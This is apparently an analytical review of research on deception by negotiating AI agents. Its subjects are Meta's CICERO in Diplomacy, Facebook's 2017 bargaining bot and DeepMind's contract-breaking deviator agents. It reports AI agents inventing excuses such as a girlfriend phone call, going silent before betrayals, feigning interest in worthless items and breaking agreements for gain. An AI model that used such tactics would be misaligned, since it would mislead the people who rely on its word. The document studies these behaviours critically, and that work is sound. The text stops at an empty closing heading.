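In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal but don't claim that CICERO planned it when it made the agreement. The developers' reply fits this case much better, since a single change of plan after the promise explains what happened.

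It is less clear what CICERO meant by agreeing. A demilitarised zone is useful mainly if it lasts for several turns, but CICERO's planner chose moves only for the current one. The language model may simply have offered what strong players tend to offer in such a position. The team encouraged this style in CICERO's opening messages. Brown and colleagues explain that they added two sample messages by Diplomacy experts to the model's input before CICERO wrote its first message of a game. Of the two samples they print, one offers to keep two provinces demilitarised and the other suggests an alliance for the game. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with such samples 73% of the time. The intent still determined the moves, but the samples encouraged CICERO to sound like a player with long-term commitments.

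By the developers' account, the agreement was a broken commitment, not a lie. It isn't deceptive under Ward's conditions either, as long as CICERO was planning to stay out when it agreed.

A more general objection to this defence is that if CICERO can change its plan at any moment without telling anyone, it can make any series of promises and attacks and still follow the rule that its messages match its current plan, so no transcript could show a violation. We also normally expect an intention to last for a while, and would hesitate to say that someone whose plans reverse every few seconds intends anything. On this view, Meta's honesty rule is empty, and we should judge CICERO by how its messages and moves affect the other players.

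How useful Meta's rule is depends on how often CICERO's plans change. Suppose England thinks France is equally likely to stay out or attack, and France always describes its current plan truthfully. If one plan in ten reverses before the orders are final, a promise to stay out should raise England's confidence from 50% to 90%. If half of them reverse, England's confidence should stay at 50%, because the promise gives it no information even though it is sincere. The rule doesn't limit how often plans may reverse.

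The critics' standard, by contrast, counts too much as deception. Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be upheld, but France could break its commitment without deceiving anyone by writing to England, "I can't stay out any longer, so cover your coast". Most people would see a big difference between sending that warning and discussing the attack with Germany while England kept relying on the agreement, as CICERO did.

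### Austria's reason for attacking Russia

In another game, CICERO played Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, but later attacked. Russia asked why and said that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab" it.

Both players knew about the agreement, and Russia learned about the attack when it happened. Park and colleagues quote no earlier message in which CICERO planned to break the agreement, so the evidence supports only the claim that it broke a commitment. CICERO's own explanation also describes a change of plan, saying that it came to expect an attack and decided to strike first.

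CICERO's explanation isn't good evidence for that story, because the language model received CICERO's planned moves without the reasons for them. The story could still be true, since CICERO's planner did predict what other players would do. Brown and colleagues write that their model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. To catch bad explanations, they had a weaker model complete messages that began with phrases such as "I moved to the English Channel because", then trained a classifier to distinguish the results from human writing. An explanation that sounded like something a player would say after a stab could still pass the classifier.

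Park and colleagues write that CICERO "explained its deception" here, but it may only have produced a typical excuse. If so, the excuse is more likely to have been false than the original agreement. On the traditional definition, it would be a lie only if CICERO believed it was false. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Park and colleagues cite in their appendix, defines lying more broadly as asserting what one does not believe. An invented reason would be a lie on his definition, if CICERO can assert things at all.

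### "I am on the phone with my" girlfriend

CICERO's infrastructure once went down for ten minutes, and it could not play. When it returned, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The defense that CICERO changed its mind doesn't apply to this statement, which wasn't about a plan. Andrew Goff told Vice that CICERO would usually answer specific questions honestly, but he was talking about its plans in the game. It had no such information to draw on when asked about itself. Brown and colleagues explain that the model invented a personal life because players often discussed theirs in the training data. Their list of blocked phrases evidently did not stop every case.

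Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have increased the other player's trust in CICERO by making it seem like a person with a girlfriend. That is a reasonable guess about its effect. In their appendix, they go further and attribute the message to a goal of winning the game by building trust. This is much less convincing, because imitation explains the message without any such goal. CICERO also had no component that estimated whether people thought it was human, and an excuse about a phone call would probably have made little difference to the value filter.

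Park and colleagues also call this message a "bald-faced lie", a term Sorensen uses for lies told without the intent to deceive, typically because everyone already knows the truth. The player who asked had no obvious way of knowing the truth, so the message was more likely to create a false belief than a bald-faced lie in Sorensen's sense would be. It is the clearest falsehood of the four examples but has the weakest connection to winning. It misleads on the signalling account if the player believed it, but it meets Ward's conditions only if CICERO gave the answer in order to influence what the player did.

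### The opponents who did not know

The player could believe that CICERO had a girlfriend only because Meta had not revealed that one of the players was an AI. Brown and colleagues say that webDiplomacy tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. But the team did not explicitly tell CICERO's opponents that they were facing an AI in that game.

The team didn't tell players about CICERO during the experiments because it wanted to see how well CICERO could pass as a human, and because it expected people who knew about it to treat it differently. There was some evidence for the second concern. In the team's earlier experiments with a message-free version of Diplomacy, several players said they had tried to work out which player was the AI so that they could attack it. After the CICERO experiments, the team informed all the participants, asked for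 consent to publish their conversations, and offered ways to contact the researchers.

The researchers knew that CICERO was not human and deliberately arranged the games so that opponents might think it was. This fits the traditional definition of deception better than most of what CICERO wrote, and it differs from CICERO's messages about its plans because it was a human decision rather than a result of training. The general warning on the website and the disclosure afterwards weaken the charge, but neither would have told a player during a game that the apology or excuse they had just received came from a program.

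Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, thinks disclosure matters more than the backstabbing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024), he says the rules of Diplomacy allow backstabbing, but players should know when they face an AI and that it can bluff them. He wants disclosure to be mandatory whether or not a system can deceive. Park and colleagues also recommend laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from people. Brown and colleagues mention the required disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one protection against manipulation, though they did not disclose their bot during their own experiment.

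Diplomacy players know that anyone may lie, but they can still be at a disadvantage if they don't know that one opponent is a program. People judge how far to trust each other partly by how a human would feel about breaking a promise or losing a friend. CICERO could write like a player with such concerns, but its planner did not account for the loss of trust that a broken promise would cause.

### Meta's response in 2024

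When the Patterns paper appeared, Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions, Ahmed (2024) reports in *AI systems are already deceiving us*. The company told the news agency AFP that the work was "purely a research project", that the models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had "no plans to use this research or its learnings in our products".

Meta's statement addressed worries about what it might do with CICERO. Meta didn't say whether the developers still thought that CICERO had only changed its mind in the North Sea game. It also neither contested nor admitted the accusation, so the statement doesn't settle which account of the messages is right. It does show that Meta chose not to repeat its 2022 defence.

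Some outside experts criticised how both sides framed the issue. Rovatsos told Science Media Centre Spain that words such as "betrayal" make AI systems sound too human, because the systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive. The objection is fair to some of Park and colleagues' language, including "expert liar", but not to their definition of deception, which requires neither the concept nor the intention.

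Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer at King's College London, objected that the definition leaves out the people who build a system and give it its goals. He was less surprised that a system playing Diplomacy would produce deceit than that its designers had not foreseen it, or had not wanted to see it. He asked which was more deceptive, the system or the company that tried to persuade people the system wouldn't lie to win. Meta's developers did foresee lying, and much of their design was meant to prevent it. His criticism applies better to what they told the public. The phrase "never intentionally backstab" suggests a reliable ally, and few readers would have understood that CICERO could drop a promise within minutes without saying so.

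### What four examples can establish

The examples refute the strongest reading of Meta's claims, because a player that is honest in the everyday sense doesn't invent a girlfriend or tell one neighbour that another wrongly expects support. But the examples can't show that CICERO was usually dishonest. Park and colleagues selected a handful of messages out of thousands because they looked deceptive. They write that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies", but they don't count how many promises it made, how many it broke, or how often its human opponents did the same.

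Selection also affects how we read each case. Park and colleagues print only some of the messages from game 438141, and one they left out may have changed CICERO's plan. The published conversations may also be incomplete, because Meta asked players for permission to release them. Players who felt cheated might have been more likely to refuse, or more eager to let others see what had happened.

Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win that game. It may have, but the win doesn't show that it did. To know, we would need to see how the game would have gone if CICERO had supported England, or had attacked without promising anything.

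The transcripts alone can't reveal whether the North Sea promise was sincere, but CICERO's internal records from the game could. The most important record would be the intent behind the promise to England:

- If it included French support for England in the North Sea, the promise was sincere and CICERO changed its plan afterwards.
- If it included an attack on England, the promise contradicted the plan, and Lewis's statement that all messages match current plans was false in this case.
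- If it included neither, or the promise concerned a later turn, CICERO had promised something it had not planned either way.

The intents behind CICERO's messages to Germany, and their times, would show whether it had already decided to attack when it wrote to England. The orders on the separate machine that updated CICERO's moves would show whether it was working with two plans at once.

If the promise did contradict the plan, the next step would be to check the other candidate messages and their scores. If the value filter took no action, the promise would look like a slip. The charge of deception would be much stronger if the filter had discarded more honest messages because England would have responded by defending itself.

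Meta released CICERO's code, so researchers with the trained models could also try to restore the game to the moment before the promise and run CICERO many times, since its choice of messages is partly random. They could then repeat the runs with England's moves fixed, so that no message could change those moves. If CICERO promised support just as often in both sets of runs, it was not making the promise to influence England, and Ward's condition on intent would not be met.

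## How often CICERO broke its word in 24 measured games

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often CICERO and its human opponents broke their word in 24 new games. CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than the humans did, although they suspected its messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected each other's. The count covers only promises about specific moves, and about half of the messages flagged as broken promises are false alarms.

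### The games

Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Across the 24 games, humans filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. A typical game lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each. CICERO wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages sent.

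Unlike the opponents in Meta's league, these players knew in advance that they would face a bot, and the researchers asked them to guess which players were bots. By the end of a game they had become good at this, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed bots and false accusations lower the score.

Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they were planning. They also marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers logged the intents that CICERO's planner produced. CICERO could not mark its own messages, so the study counts deliberate lies only for the humans.

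CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. It also finished with more supply centres on average than humans who played the same country. The difference ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to almost seven for Austria.

### From messages to promised moves

A program that checks promises automatically must first identify which move a message promises. If England tells Germany "I will support you there", the program has to identify "there" as Sweden and the supporting unit as a fleet in Norway. The researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation, a structured notation for who does what to whom in a sentence, and added Diplomacy terms to it.

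Annotators wrote these records for 8,878 passages from earlier games between humans. About half of the passages, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no move. Only 598 gave complete information, and the rest left out details such as a unit's location or exactly what the writer was agreeing to. The team then trained a language model to produce the records. The model scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of how closely its records matched the annotators', compared with 22.8 before it had seen any Diplomacy messages.

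The definition of a broken commitment is simple. If a message promises action *a*, and *A* is the set of orders that the sender finally submits, then:

broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in *A*, and 0 otherwise

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as promising to carry it out. A broken promise counts regardless of the sender's reasons, even if the sender warned the other player before breaking it.

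Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the player didn't intend to deceive, because it leaves the listener with a false belief that affects their decisions. This standard is closer to the critics' than to Meta's.

### Fewer broken commitments, more suspicion

The table shows how often each kind of player broke a commitment, and how often an attempt to persuade someone succeeded.

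| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Per message, humans broke commitments to each other twice as often as CICERO broke commitments to them. But CICERO wrote about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for a human, and a player can lower their rate per message just by writing more. Per seat, CICERO broke 1.3 commitments a game and a human broke 1.4, so most of the difference disappears. The share of promises broken would be a better measure. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) uses it for language models, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many promises each side made.

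The human players marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they got from each other. These suspicions are weak evidence of how often CICERO lied, because the players were bad at spotting lies. They suspected 162 messages from other humans, but the senders had marked only five of these as lies. The players missed the other 40 lies that humans told each other. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that humans had received, including 289 that the players had suspected, and judged only five of those 289 to be lies.

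Players may have distrusted CICERO because they recognised it as a bot, or because its messages made little sense. "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," Jonathan May, a co-author, told Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*. He added that CICERO's words did not reflect what it was doing. His criticism can be consistent with a rate of 0.76%, because a message made of stock phrases often promises no particular move and so can't count as a broken commitment.

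Humans also lied to CICERO more than to each other. They marked 273 messages to CICERO as lies, or 5.3% of the messages they sent it, and 45 messages to other humans, or 2.0% of those they sent each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent. The researchers suggest that players lied to CICERO because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

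### How accurate the count is

To test the detector, experts read about 4,800 messages and judged 28 to be lies. The detector had flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of lies it found, was 20/28, or 0.71.

These figures allow a rough correction. If 51% of the 53 flags on CICERO's messages to humans were correct, that leaves 27 real cases. If those are 71% of all real cases, the total is about 38:

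53 × 0.51 / 0.71 ≈ 38

38 / 6,960 ≈ 0.55%

The correction is rough because the experts' sample mixed messages from CICERO and humans, and the detector's error rates may differ between the two. Precision also depends on how common broken promises are. An alternative is to assume that the detector wrongly flags the same share of honest messages whoever wrote them. In the sample, that share was 19 of 4,764, or 0.4%. About 28 of CICERO's 53 flags would then be false, but only nine of the 35 between humans. After allowing for missed cases, the rates would be about 0.5% for CICERO and 1.6% for humans, a threefold difference rather than the twofold one in the raw figures. The sample also had only 39 flags, so the true precision could easily be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.66.

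Many false alarms come from misread messages. In one case, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia into Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if its unit was dislodged. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes invented a move when a player just wrote "Sure".

The deceptions that the detector misses matter more for CICERO's reputation. The detector looks back only one message, so it can miss a scheme that develops over a long conversation, and it cannot detect a false offer of friendship. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived CICERO, which was playing Turkey, by saying that Italy was open to working together against Austria. The detector could not catch this because Italy had not promised a specific move.

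### Lies and changed plans

Broken promises and deliberate lies overlapped little in the study, at least for humans. Experts judged 16 of the 1,611 messages humans sent to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. The player controlling France, for example, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the answer as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players are sometimes honest when they write and decide to break their word later. If we accept the players' own labels, the defence that CICERO just changed its mind also applies to most of the humans' broken promises.

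The senders marked as lies another 72 messages that the experts had not. Judging from the outside, the experts therefore missed almost all the messages that the senders themselves considered lies.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides a baseline for how often people lie in Diplomacy. The researchers collected 17,289 messages from 12 games between humans, some of which lasted a month. Players had to mark each message as truthful or a lie before they could send it. The researchers told them that someone who lies typically says "what [they] know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener". Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, with bonuses of $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed. They marked about 5% of their messages as lies. In the two games the researchers set aside for testing, recipients caught 42 of 207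 lies, about one in five.

This 5% can't be compared directly with CICERO's 0.76%, because it includes false excuses, false friendship and anything else that players considered a lie, whereas the 0.76% covers only moves. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) later sorted the lies by keyword in *Should I Trust You?* and found that 286 of the 842 were about moves, which is 1.7% of all messages. That figure is fairer to compare with CICERO's, though the sorting was crude and a lie about a move is not the same as a broken commitment.

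The data needed to separate CICERO's lies from its changes of plan may already exist. The researchers who studied the 24 games logged 2,632 of its intents and used them to measure persuasion. Comparing CICERO's broken promises with these intents would test Mike Lewis's claim that all its messages match its current plans, but the 2024 study reports no such comparison.

### Silence and excuses

The detector also can't count messages that CICERO never sent. In a first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on CICERO, says it generally did not lie about what it was doing, but stopped writing to a player once it had decided to betray them or do something else they would dislike. He says CICERO drafted honest messages about its plan, but its filter for strategic value rejected them all. In Meta's published description,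 that filter removed only three of eight candidate messages, though other filters could have removed the rest.

According to Zijlstra, CICERO would quite often start the following turn by saying something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and claiming that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with CICERO, which was now in a better position. Zijlstra presumes that CICERO learned the excuse from its training data, where people often apologise this way after a silence.

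The silence alone is concealment, even if CICERO breaks no promise. The excuse is a false statement about the past, and if the other player believes it, CICERO has caused a false belief that helps CICERO. Zijlstra says this happened often, so it fits Park and colleagues' definition better than a single broken promise does. It fits Ward's definition less clearly, because imitation would explain the excuse even if the excuse had no effect on the other player. The 24-game study would not have counted these excuses, because they are not promises about moves. Zijlstra gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much they would add to CICERO's rate.

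### How much the messages helped

If CICERO's messages rarely changed what anyone did, deception can't explain many of its wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in two ways.

An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Both humans and CICERO attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. Humans succeeded with other humans 21.1% of the time, and CICERO succeeded 10.9% of the time. The detector was more reliable here, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. But this measure misses false promises meant to stop the victim from reacting, which is usually their purpose in Diplomacy. If England already planned to leave its coast open and France's promise reassured it, England's orders would not change, and the promise would not count as persuasion.

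In the other test, seven copies of CICERO played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three used CICERO's normal language, sent only information about moves, or sent random messages from old games between humans. Sending only information about moves worked best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

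This suggests that CICERO's strength comes mainly from its choice of moves, but the result applies only to games against other copies of CICERO. Those copies respond little to messages, so they are hard to help or fool. The researchers mention plans for a version of CICERO limited to move information to play five to ten games against humans, which would be a better test.

Even so, the result weakens the argument in the forum essay *we need to talk about cicero* that CICERO's mix of honesty and deception must have been close to the best possible because CICERO won so often. If most of CICERO's advantage came from its moves, it could have won with a poor mix.

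### Why a low rate fits the critics' examples

CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 40 games in Meta's league. If it broke commitments there at the rate of 0.76% per message, it did so about 40 times. So Park and colleagues could have found several clear betrayals in the transcripts even if CICERO was more reliable per message than the people it played.

Most of their examples would also be hard for the detector to find. The non-aggression agreement was about a relationship, and the girlfriend excuse wasn't about the game. In a case much like the demilitarised zone, Germany agreed with France to keep their border clear and then moved into the Ruhr, and the detector missed it. The North Sea promise involved a specific kind of order, but it was conditional, and the parser had trouble with conditions.

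A rate also weights every promise equally. A player can keep dozens of small promises and then break one that makes an ally lose the game, and the ally may have trusted that promise because the player kept the others. Strong human players do this deliberately. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, is quoted in the forum essay as saying that they "pick their moments to be ruthless".

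The rate of broken promises alone can't easily show whether CICERO deceived "systematically", as Park and colleagues put it. If CICERO broke only 1% of its promises, but nearly always the ones it gained most by breaking, that would be systematic. If it broke 5% more or less at random because its language model made mistakes, it would be unreliable but not obviously deceptive. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how much CICERO gained from breaking each promise.

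Neither the examples nor the 24 games establish that CICERO is deceptive by Ward's definition, which requires, among other things, that a system choose its message because of the message's effect on the other player. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) nevertheless calls it "unambiguous" that CICERO meets the definition, because of what its messages caused others to accept.

### Pricing a false promise

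*Should I Trust You?* introduces a method for estimating what a false promise is worth. It uses CICERO's value function, the part of the program that estimates how well each player will do, to detect offers that are too good to be true. Suppose France writes to England, "Send your fleet to Norway and I'll stay out of the Channel". The method calculates three values:

- Bait is how much England gains by going to Norway instead of following its own plan, if France keeps its word.
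- Switch is how much England loses if it goes to Norway and France enters the Channel after all.
- Edge is how much an attacking France gains because England went to Norway.

If *u* is a player's expected score, *e* and *f* are England's and France's own plans, and *e′* and *f′* are the actions in France's offer, then:

Bait = u_England(e′, f′) − u_England(e, f′)

Switch = u_England(e′, f′) − u_England(e′, f)

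Edge = u_France(e′, f) − u_France(e, f)

A small neural network uses these numbers and the wording of the message to classify the offer as deceptive or not. The researchers trained it on about 1,800 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games and tested it on 1,000 others, including 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.238. Its only false alarm was an offer from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract. Correcting the parser's errors by hand raised recall only to 0.30.

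For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, to judge the same messages. It flagged 45.5% of them as lies, but only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies. That is barely better than guessing, since 8% of all the messages were lies.

The researchers also ran the new detector on a set of more than 40,000 games from Meta that includes messages from both humans and CICERO. It flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and agreed that 73% were deceptive. Deceptive offers therefore made up at least 1% of the messages examined, and probably much more, given how many lies the detector missed in the first test. The researchers don't report how many of these offers CICERO wrote, so the result doesn't measure its honesty, and no later study seems to have repeated the 2024 count. Calculating the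 same three values for the 53 broken commitments in the 24 games could show whether CICERO broke its promises mainly when it gained by doing so.

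## Two earlier negotiating agents that feigned interest or broke agreements

The studies of CICERO don't show how much it gained by breaking promises. They also can't show whether training for a high score teaches a program to mislead people, because CICERO's self-play involved no messages. Two other projects help with these questions. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a program to bargain for points and reported that it had learned to deceive. Mike Lewis, the lead author, later helped build CICERO and defended its honesty. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind built Diplomacy programs that broke their agreements, and measured how often these programs won.

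### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis and his co-authors worked at Facebook, as Meta was then called. In their task, two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole collection. The players exchange written messages, then separately enter the deal they think they have made. Both score zero if the entries differ, or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

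The values are random within certain limits. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. No item is worthless to both, so a player who gives up an item they don't value always gives the other player something of value.

The team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 5,808 dialogues between them. The workers earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score.

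The program first learned to imitate these dialogues. Its neural network was given one player's values and learned to predict the conversation word by word, including the other player's messages. After this training, the program wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.

The team then trained the program on its score by having it bargain with a fixed copy of the imitator in 4,086 simulated conversations. The training made the program's words more probable when it scored above its recent average and less probable when it scored below. The reward did not depend on whether the words were true. The team kept the copy fixed because, according to Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, two programs that both kept learning developed their own language for negotiating.

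The last addition was planning. Before each message, the program drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. Lewis and colleagues saw that choosing messages by score could affect honesty. They noted that a program that only imitated the workers would rarely produce a deceptive message, because the workers were "generally honest", but that such a message might still earn a high reward.

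The team tested four versions against the imitator and against new workers. Scores are out of 10 and count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Version | Score against imitator | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on score | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained on score, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

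The gains against the imitator were large but mostly disappeared against people. The last version outscored its human partners, but only because it lowered their scores more than its own. Workers who bargained with each other averaged 6.0.

### A request for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their models feigned interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. They print one example, from the version with both score training and planning. The items were four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the program, and everything else was worth nothing. For the human, each book was worth 1 point, and the hats and ball were worth 2 apiece.

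The program first offered the ball in return for everything else. The human refused, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything". The program then said that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest, and the human accepted. The program scored 10 and the human scored 6.

This is weak evidence of deception. The program asked for the books but never said that it valued them, so it didn't lie on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. A request can still mislead, because people usually ask for what they want. Facebook's own post describes this inference, explaining that a player who says they want the ball "must value it highly". The human made the only clearly false statement in the exchange, since the ball was worth 2 points to them.

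Asking for the books may not have helped, either. In another printed example, the same version of the program valued a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at nothing. Its first message offered the balls and asked for the rest. When the human refused, it repeated the demand and again finished with 10 points to the human's 6, this time without feigning interest in anything.

The human in the first example may not have lost much. A more demanding partner might have insisted on one of the hats and scored 8, leaving the program with 5. If the request for the books made the final offer look more generous than it was, the human probably lost about two points because of it.

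Whether the request meets Ward's condition on intent depends on why the program made it. The program would score 10 with or without the books, so it had no reason to want them for themselves. It may have asked for them because large opening demands led to better deals in its simulations. Or it may have written a typical opening, since "everything else" is a natural thing to say when haggling. The simulated scores of the ten candidates could help to separate these explanations. If an honest request for the hats scored clearly worse, the program probably chose its opening for the effect on the human.

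Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs" and that children learn relatively late. Their program had no separate estimate of what its partner believed or valued. It predicted both sides of the conversation with one network, which was given only the program's own values. So it could learn that a demand followed by a concession tends to work, without representing why. Alex Rudnicky, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly said in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* that a bot can work through complex human behaviours "without having to truly understand" them. Ward's conditions don't require that kind of understanding.

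### Where the tactic came from

Lewis and colleagues say only that such cases were "numerous". They don't report how often the program asked for worthless items, how often it later gave them up, or whether it scored more when it did. They also don't compare how often the four versions did this, so their results don't show that training on the score made the behaviour more common.

The bot may have learned the tactic from the workers. Facebook's post calls it one "that people use regularly", but also says the bot discovered it while trying to achieve its goals. A news report quoted in Stare Into the Lights My Pretties' *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie* says Facebook wasn't sure whether the bot had learned the trick from human negotiators or discovered it by accident. Both could be true if a few workers used the tactic and the reward then led the bot to use it more often.

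Facebook released the dialogues and the code, so other researchers could check whether the program picked up this behavior by imitating people. They would count how often the workers asked for an item worth nothing to them and later conceded it, then do the same for each version of the program. If the workers did it as often as the program, imitation would be enough to explain the behavior. If the program's rate rose sharply with score training or planning, the aim of winning would be the better explanation.

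Somewhat better evidence suggests that pursuing points distorted another kind of message. The version with both additions commonly began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the workers' dialogues, messages that begin this way often come at the end, and the partner rarely keeps bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the program therefore predicted that the phrase would help get its offer accepted. They classify this as a linguistic error. But if they are right about the cause, the program signalled agreement when it did not agree, because of the effect on its partner, which fits Ward's idea of intent better than the request for the books does. People found these messages frustrating, but can't have been fooled for long, since the counter-offer came in the same message.

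In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception in the same task by eight language models that had not been told to deceive. Their preferred measure was how far the conversation moved the listener's beliefs away from the truth, as estimated by another model. By this measure, the models deceived least in bargaining, out of four tasks, which the researchers attribute to most of the models playing badly and answering literally. But when they compared several measures, a model acting as judge found false information in about 40% of the bargaining messages, as high a share as in any of the four tasks. Telling the models to maximise their score markedly reduced the distortion of beliefs. So instructing these models to win did not make them more misleading at this task, although the 2017 program was trained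 to win rather than instructed to.

The clearest deception in the 2017 experiment came from the researchers, who told the workers that they were bargaining with other people. Few of the workers seem to have noticed that they were bargaining with an AI. CICERO's developers only withheld from the human players that one of their opponents was an AI.

### Contracts between Diplomacy programs

In DeepMind's study, by contrast, Kramár and colleagues measured how much agents gained by breaking agreements over thousands of games, but they themselves wrote the rules the agents followed when breaking them.

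The team began with programs that already played Diplomacy without communication. These had first imitated human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. One network proposed moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning from the board position. The team froze both networks and added a way for the programs to negotiate by agreeing on contracts rather than writing messages. Each contract limited what two players could do on the next turn.

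The team tested two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. A program proposes it when simulations of the next turn suggest that peace would improve the program's own chances.

The other kind of contract specifies every move that both players will make. Each program can propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses one from all those it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. If a program proposes contracts that favor itself too much, its partner will therefore usually make a deal with another player.

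To find a contract that both sides might accept, the programs approximate a rule from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains:

(France's chance with the deal − its chance without) × (England's chance with the deal − its chance without)

Suppose France and England each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises France to 16% and England to 12% scores 6 × 2 = 12. One that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16, so the programs prefer it, even though the total gain is the same.

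Negotiation helped a lot as long as every program kept its contracts. Programs that could make peace contracts won up to 56% more often than otherwise identical programs that could not communicate. With contracts that specified every move, they won up to 2.49 times as often.

### What it paid to break a contract

The team then introduced programs they call deviators, which could break their contracts. The Simple Deviator negotiates like the others, then chooses its moves as if it had never agreed to anything. It may keep a contract by chance.

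The Conditional Deviator also negotiates like the others, but then chooses its best move on the assumption that its partner will keep the agreement. It breaks the agreement if doing so has a higher estimated value than the best move that keeps it. For example, suppose France and England have agreed to peace. If France estimates that it has a 20% chance of winning with its best peaceful move and a 21% chance if it attacks while England keeps the peace, it attacks.

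Both types beat the programs that always kept their agreements. Kramár and colleagues report that the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as those programs. They ran 10,000 games for each mix of deviators and honest programs, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

The researchers programmed these agents to break agreements, so the result can't show that training to win produces betrayal. It shows that betrayal works well when opponents trust every contract and never respond to a breach. Under those conditions, a program that could learn whether to keep its contracts would have a strong incentive to break them.

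When negotiating, a deviator picks contracts exactly as an honest program does, on the assumption that both sides will comply. It always checks whether breaking the contract would be better, but only later, when it chooses its moves. The "false promises regarding future actions" that Kramár and colleagues describe were therefore not premeditated deception in the sense used for CICERO. They probably still count as deception on Park and colleagues' definition, since the pattern is systematic and the partner wrongly expects cooperation. Ward's condition on intent is harder to meet, because the program did not choose the contract to mislead anyone. A deviator that looked for contracts that were profitable to break might have won even more, but the team did not build one.

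CICERO chose its moves in a similar way, but gave a small bonus to moves that fitted its conversations. Its human opponents could also remember a betrayal and stop cooperating, whereas the honest programs in this first experiment kept signing contracts with players that had just attacked them.

### Shunning and punishment

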